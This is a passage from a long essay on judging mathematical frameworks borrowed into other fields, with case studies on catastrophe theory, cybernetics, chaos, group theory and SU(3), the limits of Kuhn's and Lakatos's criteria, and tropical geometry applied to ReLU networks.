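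The bandwagon still produced useful results. By 2003, *What Causes Cancer*, by the Nobel laureate J. Michael Bishop, could summarise a detailed genetic account of the disease for general readers. Drugs that block the products of particular oncogenes now keep many patients alive. But the bandwagon probably also held back other useful work. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center moved from immunology to molecular biology in the 1980s, and immunology later produced some of the most effective cancer treatments.

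The correlation dimension, which economists and neuroscientists used to look for chaos in their records, was a package of the same kind. Anyone with a long record and a computer could calculate it and publish the result. But oncogene projects could fail more easily. A biologist who puts a suspected oncogene into healthy cells may find that nothing happens, while the correlation dimension calculation gave a low number for coloured noise as readily as for chaos. Doable problems explain why a framework spreads quickly, but they don't show whether it will prove useful.

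### How readers react to equations

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson recruited 200 people online who had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. The model and equation came from a paper on reaction times and had nothing to do with either abstract.

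| Field of degree | Raters | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is small compared with the variation among individual raters (a standard deviation of 21 points), and the medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Experience did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among raters who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. But most raters had only a master's degree, and Eriksson paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so a referee might well take more care. He also notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups.

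In biology, papers with more equations seem to be cited less, which is not what one would expect if equations impress readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations those papers received up to 2011. Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Citations from non-theoretical papers fell by 35%, while citations from theoretical papers hardly changed. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

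Other researchers interpreted the citation data differently. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, repeated the analysis but let the effect of equations on citations differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, each additional equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations. Gibbons also suggested that biologists may be less interested in theory, which could be sensible if most new theories are wrong. Citation counts cannot distinguish this lower interest from a dislike of equations. Chitnis and Smith (2012) blamed readers in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*.

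The effect is weaker in physics, if it exists at all. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in *Physical Review Letters*. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), who had collected the data, responded in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that the data were too noisy to attribute lower citations to mathematics.

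The findings on abstracts and on citations can both be true, because admiring a paper takes less effort than using it. Eriksson's raters only had to form an impression, so an equation they couldn't follow didn't get in their way. But a biologist who wants to test a model has to understand it. So a framework could gain prestige in a field while experimenters ignore it and theorists cite one another. This is a guess, since neither study followed the same readers from first impression to citation, but it fits the complaint in *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* that theorists and experimenters in ecology and evolution still fail to communicate.

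### Publishing without data

Mathematicians who have spent years learning a theory gain from finding new fields where it might apply. They can often publish there without collecting data, by stating assumptions, proving a theorem and calling for experiments. A mathematical referee can check the proof but may not know whether the assumptions describe real dogs or real markets. A referee from the field may know this but be unable to check the mathematics. The critical positivity ratio, for example, appeared in a psychology journal although its use of the Lorenz equations made no sense.

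Most of the evidence for these incentives is personal testimony. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations. His coauthor, Jacob Steinhardt, admits that one of his own papers discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with its algorithm. They call a theorem spurious if it lends authority to experimental results without supporting the paper's main claims.

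In machine learning, at least, theorems seem to do little for a paper's chances of acceptance. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) tested which surface features of a paper correlate with conference acceptance. On a common scale, the number of words such as "Theorem" and "Lemma" had a weight of 0.03 in one set of papers and 0.06 in another, compared with about 0.48 for the paper's length. These are only correlations, and counting such words doesn't separate spurious theorems from necessary ones. Still, reviewers in machine learning usually know some mathematics, and Eriksson's mathematically trained raters weren't impressed either.

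The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who warned that mathematics can make absurd ideas look impressive, thought the problem went beyond career incentives. One example in his 1962 essay was Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which people used to explain why a gas's average behaviour over time matches its average over all possible states. The theorem requires an assumption about the gas that is about as hard to justify as the conclusion, so the difficulty of the proof makes it hard to see how little has been explained.

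The economist Paul Romer made a similar charge in 2015, calling the fault "mathiness". He meant writing that mixes words and symbols without connecting them precisely. One model of economic growth he criticized had an input called "location". The word is familiar, but Romer found nothing that tied the symbol to a measurable quantity.

Eugene Wigner's 1960 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences" is the classic case for trusting mathematics beyond the facts that suggested it. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. Physicists found the rules of matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory, from a few simple problems, and the rules then gave the right energy for helium, which was well beyond those problems. Wigner could not explain why this works so often,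 but physicists would have missed some of their best results if they had refused to trust mathematics in this way.

*The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* replies to Wigner that exact equations seldom hold for living things, and recommends weaker statements, such as that a population survives only if its growth rate is above one. This is too cautious, because an approximate equation can still predict something new, as the landscape model of worm cells did. But all of Wigner's examples are successes, which people know because someone made the measurements. His essay is a good reason to try borrowed mathematics in a new field, but not to believe the result before someone has tested it there.

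### When difficult mathematics becomes cheap

The difficulty of a result used to be weak evidence of its value, since few people would spend two years proving theorems about a model they thought worthless. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems produce machine-checked proofs of famous open problems. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that the effort needed to produce a correct proof is falling towards zero, while a community's shared understanding of why a result matters remains scarce. Lehalle also reports that several journals stopped evaluating new manuscripts because automated submissions had overwhelmed them.

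Something similar has already happened to prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024, using the wording of abstracts to estimate who had written with AI. Authors who started using AI posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls such AI-assisted work "polished mediocrity". The preprint study did not examine equations.

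In mathematics, the evidence is still mostly anecdotal. *Physics Letters B* published an article based on an idea from the AI model GPT-5, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim concluded that the idea was wrong. Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes his warning about results "that look impressive because the formalism is sophisticated". The preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a year's suspension for posting unchecked AI output such as invented references (CERN Courier, 2026). That rule may catch careless authors, but it won't keep out correct theorems about models that do not fit any real system.

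Some leading mathematicians think people are already mistaking the signal for the goal. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed and that groups of mathematicians can learn to interpret what AI produces.

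Making proofs easier to produce and check could also help with borrowed frameworks. If a computer checks the proof, a referee has more time to ask whether the assumptions fit. Lehalle wants authors to show which hypotheses each step of an argument uses, and where the argument is weakest. A biologist could then see what must be true of real cells for the theorem to apply to them.

### How fields drop a framework

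Frameworks decline most visibly when they are publicly refuted. The 1977 attack on catastrophe theory damaged its standing in the social sciences, and the 2013 critique of the thresholds for happiness led a journal to withdraw them. Better tools can also weaken a framework, as when tests with surrogate data exposed many false claims of chaos. Cybernetics lost many of its university programmes when their founders retired or died. Some ideas remained in use without the framework's name, such as feedback in engineering and the cusp in ecology.

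Some bibliometric evidence suggests that the loss of leading scientists affects who contributes to a field. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. But the study covered biomedical specialities rather than borrowed mathematics, and new people can enter an area without dropping its framework.

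That study does not show how often retirement ends a framework compared with refutation or a better tool. Absorption is especially hard to count because, as the sociologist Robert Merton described, an idea can become so familiar that people use it without citing its source. A search for "catastrophe theory" would miss work such as Wagener's paper on the polluted lake. A falling count of papers therefore does not distinguish researchers who gave up the theory from those who kept it but stopped mentioning it.

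## Which signs separated lasting frameworks from fashionable ones?

Catastrophe theory, cybernetics and chaos theory each had uses that lasted and uses that researchers abandoned. Seven differences between the lasting and abandoned uses recur across the three histories, and they can serve as signs of whether a framework will prove useful. Readers can look for most of these signs within a few years of a framework's introduction, before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

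### The seven signs

Fit of assumptions means that the new system meets the conditions of the theorem being applied to it. Light has the potential function that Thom's theorem requires, but nobody wrote one down for aggression in dogs. Readers can check for fit early by listing the theorem's conditions and looking for the author's argument that the system meets each one. Zeeman's social models usually lack this argument. The biologists who later returned to Thom's landscapes supplied it, at least for a broad class of gene networks.

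A reader can test whether a theorem is necessary by crossing out the mathematics, keeping the plain description, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Without Shannon's theorem, an engineer cannot calculate the limit of a noisy channel and has little reason to think there is one. Ashby's law of requisite variety, when applied to a company without listing disturbances and responses, yields only advice that any manager could give. The test is less reliable than it looks, because a conclusion often seems obvious after reading it. It works better if someone who has not seen the paper first says what they expect it to conclude.

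A novel prediction is a number that someone commits to before the measurement and that could turn out wrong. Feigenbaum published the ratio 4.669 before Libchaber's group measured 4.4 in mercury. Losada's formula for business teams matched its data far more closely, but apparently because its makers had adjusted it to fit. When a prediction was made therefore matters more than how closely it matches the data. Early on, a reader can ask which result would count against the framework and whether anyone has published a figure for it.

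For a null comparison, researchers run the same method on data that contain nothing of interest. Rogers and colleagues did this with simulated populations before studying wild ones. A similar test with coloured noise would have exposed the weakness of the method that found attractors in climate records and brain waves. Of the seven checks, this one needs the fewest resources, only the original program and some artificial data. The hard part is choosing artificial data that resemble the real data in every respect except the one in dispute.

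Psychologists fairly tested information theory against simpler measures, with mixed results. Entropy predicted Hyman's reaction times better than the number of lamps did, but the number of familiar chunks described short-term memory better than the number of bits did. Anyone can run a similar test by applying the simplest available method to the same data, though a supporter of the framework may not try very hard to make the simpler method work.

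Measurability at scale matters because some well-defined quantities are impossible to estimate for a system of real size. Sociologists who borrowed the idea of feedback lacked the long, consistent records of errors that control engineers had. Researchers can check for this problem early by comparing the data a method needs with the data that exist, and by seeing how the requirement grows with the system. Under Leonard Smith's strict rule for the correlation dimension, an attractor of dimension 10 would require about 17 quadrillion data points. Even under a milder rule, success on a small example is poor evidence about a large one if the requirement grows exponentially.

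One sign is whether a framework's users state the conditions under which it stops working. Francis and Wonham stated the conditions under which a controller must contain a model, while Conant and Ashby titled their paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A reader can look for a description of some system to which the framework does not apply, and can check whether its supporters respond to a failure by narrowing the claim or by explaining the failure away.

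### The historical cases in one table

The table applies the signs to one lasting and one abandoned use of each framework. An asterisk marks a cell that nobody had the evidence to fill in when that use first became popular.

| Sign | Caustics in optics (lasted) | Models of dogs, prisons and war (abandoned) | Channel capacity in communication (lasted) | Cybernetics in social science (abandoned) | Period doubling in fluids and circuits (lasted) | Attractors in climate and brain records (abandoned) |
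|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of assumptions | Yes: travel time is a potential | Unknown: nobody wrote down a potential | Yes: engineers can measure the noise | Unknown: nobody wrote down the feedback equation | Yes*: the doublings themselves were the evidence | Doubtful: the theorem assumes no noise |
| Necessity of the theorem | Yes: it gives the possible forms | No: two stable behaviours are enough | Yes: it gives the limit | No: the word "feedback" was enough | Yes: it gives 4.669 | Yes: it justifies rebuilding the attractor |
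| Novel prediction | Yes*: Berry's umbilic effects | Hardly any: the reef fish | Yes*: codes came near the limit in 1993 | No: Grey Walter complained of this | Yes*: 4.4 in mercury | No: the dimension came from the data |
| Null comparison | Passed: ordinary light lacks these exponents | Failed: some surface fits any points | Passed: guessing gets half the digits wrong | Missing: nobody made one | Passed: a flatter hump gives 7.28 | Failed*: coloured noise has a low dimension too |
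| Simpler rival | Beaten: ray tracing treats one lens at a time | Not beaten: a thermostat has the same gap | Beaten: repeating digits wastes the channel | Not beaten: plain description did as well | Beaten: no rival gives the ratio | Not beaten*: random models did as well |
| Measurability at scale | Yes: brightness and wavelength | No: the scales have no units | Yes: engineers count errors | No: too few consistent records | Just*: four doublings in mercury | No*: records too short |
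| Stated limits | Yes: stable caustics only | Partly: Zeeman gave some, enthusiasts ignored them | Yes: Shannon's editorial | Partly: Wiener gave some, enthusiasts ignored them | Partly: Feigenbaum expected it very widely | Partly*: Grassberger objected in 1986 |

Channel capacity shows how a calculation can be enough to compare a framework with a simpler rival. If a channel flips 11% of its digits, an engineer who knows no information theory might send every digit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. That cuts the error rate to about 3.4%, but it uses three transmitted digits for each digit of content. Shannon's theorem shows that the error rate can be made as low as one likes with about two transmitted digits for each digit of content.

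Of the 42 cells, 33 have no asterisk. For the social uses of catastrophe theory and cybernetics, documents from the time show that these judgments don't depend on hindsight. Sussmann and Zahler made most of the complaints in the catastrophe theory column between 1976 and 1978, when the theory was most popular, and Wiener doubted the social scientists' data from the beginning.

The attractors are a harder case because in 1984 a sympathetic reader would have seen a sound theorem, a definite number and a method that anyone could run. Osborne and Provenzale published the decisive objection five years later, but someone could have tested the method on coloured noise in 1984, since that took only a computer and random numbers. The novel predictions need their asterisks because a reader at the time could see that someone had committed to a result, but not that the result would turn out right.

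Checking for null comparisons and simpler rivals separated all six columns correctly. Three other signs were less reliable. Needing a theorem is a weak sign, since the people who looked for attractors needed Takens's theorem and were still mostly wrong. Stated limits are marked "partly" in four of the six columns, because a founder's caution has little effect on followers. Insisting on fit of assumptions would have led a reader to dismiss one of the best results in chaos theory, because nobody could show in advance that heated mercury would behave like a map with one smooth hump.

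### A test on group theory

Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is a fairer test of these signs because it played no part in choosing them. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a ball. If a quantum system's laws stay the same under a group of transformations, its states fall into families whose members are turned into one another by those transformations, and the group determines the possible sizes of these families. Under rotations, for example, a family with angular momentum j has 2j + 1 members, and a magnetic field gives each a slightly different energy.

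Eugene Wigner was the first to apply this widely in quantum physics. Borrelli and Friedrich's *Eugene Wigner and the bliss of the 'Gruppenpest'* describes how he showed, in papers from 1926 and 1927, that the clusters of lines in the light from atoms follow from the symmetry of space and the interchangeability of electrons.

Many physicists hated group theory. Scholz (2006), in *Introducing Groups into Quantum Theory (1926–1930)*, traces the nickname *Gruppenpest*, or "group plague", to September 1928, when Paul Ehrenfest asked Wolfgang Pauli for help understanding "terribly many papers on the group-pest". John Slater wanted to be rid of group theory, and in 1929 he calculated the energies of complicated atoms with determinants, a piece of older algebra that physicists already knew. nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, quotes Slater's autobiography, in which he remembers feeling outraged.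 The practical results had seemed negligible to him, yet everyone felt they had to learn the subject to stay in the mainstream. Colleagues told him that he had "slain" the plague, and he thought no other work of his had been so popular.

In 1930, the assumptions of group theory fit atoms extremely well, because an isolated atom has no preferred direction and electrons are exactly alike. But Slater had a simpler method that gave the same energies, so group theory was correct but not needed to calculate them.

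In chemistry it did worse. Walter Heitler tried to explain chemical bonds by the pairing of electron spins, and warned in January 1928 that his formulas were very rough and covered only some molecules. By September he was claiming a "complete equivalence" between his theory and the chemists' electron-pair account of two-atom molecules. The theory predicted no effects that chemists didn't already know. Hermann Weyl extended it to larger molecules with elegant algebra, but applying it required energies that were hard to calculate. In most organic molecules the bond turned out to depend mainly on how the electrons are spread in space, which Weyl's scheme largely ignored. Scholz reports that chemists never adopted the scheme. They preferred the molecular orbitals of Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken, which were easier to use and closer to how they already pictured molecules.

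So someone who relied on these signs would have been right about chemical bonds, and also right that most people who calculated atomic spectra could manage without group theory, at least until Giulio Racah adapted it to complex spectra in the 1940s. But a physicist who concluded in 1930 that group theory had no future in physics would have been badly mistaken.

By 1961 experimenters had found a confusing number of new particles. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently sorted eight of them, including the proton and the neutron, into one family of a group called SU(3). Two whole numbers, p and q, label each family of this group, and the number of members is

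(p + 1)(q + 1)(p + q + 2)/2.

The formula gives 8 when p = q = 1. At a conference in Geneva in July 1962, physicists discussed a second set of particles, all extremely short-lived. There were nine: four called Δ, three called Σ\* and two called Ξ\*. The formula never gives nine, so if these particles belonged together, at least one was missing.

The physics blog Backreaction (2006) recounts how Ne'eman worked out whether the nine known particles belonged to a family of 10 (p = 3, q = 0), 15 (p = 2, q = 1) or 27 (p = q = 2). The two larger families also required particles that should have appeared when positive kaons struck neutrons. On a bus to the conference, Ne'eman met Sulamith and Gerson Goldhaber, who had done that experiment and seen no such particles. That left the family of 10, which had one empty place, for a negatively charged particle with a strangeness of −3. Strangeness is a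 property that the strong nuclear force cannot change, and the particles already found had values of 0, −1 and −2.

The mass came from a formula by Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo, which implies that masses in this family rise in equal steps. Experimenters later used values of 1238, 1385 and 1532 MeV for the known masses (the proton's is 938). Both steps are 147, so the next mass should be 1679. Gell-Mann had also heard about the Goldhabers' result. After a talk, he and Ne'eman raised their hands, and the chairman called on Gell-Mann, who predicted a particle at 1685 MeV and named it the omega-minus. He added that it would live far longer than the other nine because it could decay only through the weak force.

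Barnes, Connolly and colleagues (1964) took about 100,000 photographs of particle tracks at Brookhaven National Laboratory and reported a single event in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*. The particle had a mass of 1686 ± 12 MeV and the predicted charge, strangeness and slow decay. *Ω Baryons* (Takahashi, 2026) lists the current value of the mass as 1672.45 ± 0.29 MeV, so Gell-Mann's prediction was less than 1% too high. Some error was likely because SU(3) is only an approximate symmetry. If it were exact, all ten particles would have the same mass. The predicted spin of 3/2 was much harder to check, and according to Backreaction in 2006, no measurement had been really conclusive until then.

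The theorem gave reasons why the steps in mass should be equal, why the series should end with the next particle, and why the Goldhabers' kaons mattered. Simply extending the pattern would have predicted that particle nearly as well, since the groups of four, three and two suggest a group of one. Gell-Mann recalls in *1962 International Conference at Geneva and the birth of quarks* that he was struck by the two equal intervals in mass. But extending the pattern supplies none of those reasons, so the theorem added something here that it did not add for Slater's atoms.

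Few people at the conference noticed the prediction. The physicist Harry Lipkin, quoted in Science 2.0, recalled that Sheldon Glashow and J. J. Sakurai had already proposed the particle in a paper, but nobody thought it important enough to include in a talk. People notice a novel prediction before it is tested only if they are looking for one.

The same framework therefore did poorly in chemistry in 1930 and very well in particle physics in 1962, and both verdicts were reasonable. The signs seem to work for judging a particular application at a particular time, but they are much less useful for judging the whole future of a branch of mathematics.

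### Kuhn's criteria and Lakatos's programmes

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, names five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena or new relationships among known ones, which is close to novel prediction. Consistency with other accepted theories overlaps with fit of assumptions.

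Kuhn's other three criteria, accuracy, simplicity and scope, would have given fashionable frameworks too much credit. Losada's formula was accurate in the sense that it agreed with the data at hand. Thom's list of seven forms was simple. Proponents of cybernetics promised that it would cover machines, animals and societies, a far wider scope than any engineer's theory of amplifiers. Scientists are right to value scope when they choose between two established theories of the same facts, because both have already succeeded somewhere, but the wide scope of a newly borrowed framework is usually just a promise. Kuhn's list also has nothing like a null comparison, perhaps because the theories he had in mind, such as those of Copernicus and Newton, made predictions that random data could hardly match.

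Kuhn thought that scientists who share these criteria can still reasonably disagree, since the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a more pessimistic conclusion, using the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose one sign ranks three competing frameworks A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three signs, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A majority of signs gives no winner, and Arrow's theorem implies that every other method of combining such rankings breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* disputes Okasha's conclusion by giving more weight to the subjective part of Kuhn's account. It is sensible to use the seven signs to set a minimum standard for a claim rather than add them up, since a minimum standard needs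 no overall ranking.

Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a belt of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Lakatos's favourite example of success was Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had predicted using Newton's theory.

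No experiment can refute a borrowed theorem that serves as a framework's hard core. The framework can fail only in its protective belt, the assumptions that connect the theorem to the data, such as that visits to the prison welfare officer measure tension. Fit of assumptions should therefore be a separate sign, although Lakatos did not need one.

Lakatos and Elie Zahar later relaxed the definition of novelty, so that a known fact counts as novel if the core of the programme was not devised to explain it and no rival predicts it. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein did not design general relativity to explain this, but the theory predicted the right amount. The relaxed definition makes novel predictions easier to find early, since researchers can test a framework on old data that was not used to build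 it. It also makes cheating easier, because outsiders can rarely tell which facts the inventor set out to explain.

Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggests a useful addition to the seven signs. He accused Carnap of starting with the question of how evidence supports scientific theories and ending with technical puzzles about coloured balls in an urn. In the worst case, Lakatos wrote, people solve only problems they created while working on the original one. A reader can check a framework for this by counting how many of its recent papers answer a question that the field had before the framework arrived. Information theory passes this check easily in communication engineering.

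### Hindsight, late successes and comebacks

The most serious objection to the signs is that they come from cases whose outcomes are already known. Faults are easy to find in a theory that failed, and anyone who searches long enough will find seven features that the lasting frameworks share.

The pairs reduce this problem somewhat, because a lasting use and an abandoned use of one framework share much of their mathematics and prestige. Criticisms published at the time help more. Group theory is an independent test, but only one, and it is famous because it succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* describes a school, including Kuhn and Lakatos, that judges theories of scientific rationality against the history of science. This approach has the same weakness, because a standard that has to approve of whatever scientists kept cannot be used to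 criticise their choices.

Nobody seems to have done the study needed to establish how well these signs predict which frameworks last. Researchers would have to list all the frameworks that a field borrowed in, say, 1975, have people score them using only papers from that year, and then check which ones lasted. Without such a study, we don't know how often a framework that lacks a sign succeeds anyway, so the signs remain a plausible checklist with an unknown error rate.

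Another objection is that some mathematics takes decades to find an application. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, and Einstein used it in general relativity in 1915. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to recover a function from its totals along straight lines. From the 1970s, CT scanners used the same principle to build pictures of the body's interior from the total X-ray absorption along lines through it. Someone applying the seven signs to Radon's paper in 1930 would have found no application to score.

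But nobody in 1930 claimed that Radon's transform explained anything in medicine. Mathematicians kept it and Riemann's geometry for their own reasons, with little burden on anyone else. When the applications arrived, the signs appeared quickly. The absorption of X-rays fits Radon's assumptions well, and general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit within weeks of reaching its final form. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the mathematics behind CT scanning, worked it out himself and learned of Radon's paper only later.

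People also remember mathematics that succeeded after a long delay and forget mathematics that has yet to succeed. In 1878 the mathematician J. J. Sylvester proposed describing chemical bonds with a branch of algebra called invariant theory. Half a century later Weyl arrived at the same algebra from quantum mechanics, which seemed to vindicate Sylvester, but chemists never adopted this bond scheme. Scholz mentions that related algebra has recently attracted interest in quantum computing, so Sylvester's idea may still prove useful, though probably not in chemistry.

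Lakatos would have objected to any instant verdict, because a degenerating programme can recover, sometimes after a very long time. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but they were right not to give up on it. Lakatos's own school made an embarrassing mistake in 1974, when Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

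Lakatos therefore said that scientists could use his standards to appraise a programme's present condition but not to decide what to work on. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that a rule that never requires anyone to do anything is no different from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos's letters contain no developed answer and describes the problem as open.

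Applying the rules to individual claims, rather than to what researchers choose to study, partly solves this problem. A referee can reject the claim that brain waves come from a simple attractor until someone compares the waves with coloured noise. This gives the rules practical consequences without stopping anyone from studying attractors. Lakatos came close to this position when he allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures.

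Finally, experts once dismissed neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what simple networks cannot do. For instance, a single unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold cannot detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input is on alone, so each input's weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

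Minsky and Papert's theorem about single-layer perceptrons is correct, but the pessimism about neural networks went well beyond what it proved. Two ReLU units can compute XOR as max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help much in general, but they did not prove it. People applied their argument to networks with several layers, which its assumptions did not fit.

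The enthusiasts of the 1960s would also have done badly on the signs, and deservedly, because their machines could do very little of what they promised. The main change after that was in measurability at scale, or something very like it. Researchers got better training methods, far more data and much faster computers, and in 2012 a network with many layers won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Someone applying the seven signs in 1970 would have been right to reject the claims made for neural networks but badly wrong to end the research.

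### What to require now, and what to invest in

Four signs are close to requirements for a claim made today: null comparison, simpler rival, measurability at scale and fit of assumptions. If random data give the same result, the result doesn't support the claim. If a plainer method does as well, the result may be true, but the framework deserves no credit for it. Group theory in atomic physics was roughly in this position after Slater. If nobody can estimate the quantity for a system of the relevant size, the claim is about smaller systems, and its author should say so.

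A confirmed novel prediction can substitute for direct evidence that a framework's assumptions fit, as with the heated mercury, because a precise number that comes out right is itself evidence that the assumptions hold well enough. The positivity ratio had neither well-fitting assumptions nor a confirmed novel prediction.

The other three signs help more in deciding how much effort to invest. Novel predictions are the strongest evidence, but they take time. Finding the omega-minus took two years, and finding good codes for noisy channels took forty-five. A young framework without novel predictions is therefore still worth a small initial effort, which should include asking what its first prediction will be.

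Whether the theorem is necessary mainly determines who has to learn the mathematics. Weather forecasters, for example, can run their models many times without knowing what a Lyapunov exponent is. When the theorem is necessary, as with SU(3) in 1962, at least a few people in the field have to understand it properly, which can take years of training.

The limits that supporters state for a framework are better evidence about the supporters than about the mathematics. They still help a newcomer decide whether to spend years on the framework, because a newcomer has to rely on experts to say where it fails.

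## Does tropical geometry help to interpret neural networks?

Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. It suits neural networks with ReLU units because each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and takes the maximum of that sum and zero. It has helped mathematicians work out how many layers a network needs, but so far it has explained little about what trained networks have learned.

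### Arithmetic with maxima

The two tropical operations are

a ⊕ b = max(a, b) and a ⊙ b = a + b.

So 3 ⊕ 5 = 5 and 3 ⊙ 5 = 8. Tropical division is ordinary subtraction, and the tropical square of x is x + x, or 2x. A tropical polynomial is therefore a maximum of linear functions. For instance, 0 ⊕ x ⊕ (−2 ⊙ x²) is max(0, x, 2x − 2). Its graph consists of straight pieces and bends only upwards. A tropical rational function is one tropical polynomial divided by another, which is one maximum minus another in ordinary terms, so its graph can bend upwards or downwards.

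Ordinary arithmetic turns into tropical arithmetic when very large numbers are measured on a logarithmic scale. The sum of 10² and 10³ is 1,100, whose logarithm is 3.04, close to 3, the maximum of the two exponents. With a million as the base instead of ten, the logarithm is about 3.0000001. Mathematicians originally wanted tropical geometry to study how ordinary polynomials behave at extreme values.

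A network with three ReLU units shows the connection to neural networks:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The graph of f is a tent. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is flat everywhere else. The two units with positive output weights add up to max(0, x, x − 2, 2x − 2), and x − 2 can be dropped because it is always less than x. The other unit contributes max(0, 2x − 2), so

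f(x) = max(0, x, 2x − 2) − max(0, 2x − 2).

The first maximum bends at 0 and 2, and the second at 1. These three breakpoints divide the line into four linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that one can always rewrite a network this way if its weights are whole numbers, its added constants are any real numbers, and each unit outputs the larger of its total and a fixed threshold. Such networks compute exactly the tropical rational functions, which are the continuous piecewise linear functions with whole-number slopes. Zhang and colleagues consider the whole-number condition mild, because fractions can approximate any weights, and multiplying through by a common denominator only rescales the output. They credit Arora and colleagues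 with showing earlier that ReLU networks with arbitrary weights compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions.

Zhang and colleagues' own contribution was a way to count linear pieces by counting the upper corners of a polytope. For example, each term of max(0, x, x − 2, 2x − 2) corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its slope and its constant. The four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, −2) and (2, −2) form a parallelogram. Its three upper corners represent the terms that are largest for some range of x, and the lower corner represents x − 2, which is never the largest. For a network with d inputs and L layers of at most n units each, this method gives an upper limit of order n^(d(L−1)) linear pieces, which grows much faster with depth than with width. They point out that this is no better than a limit others had already found by different means.

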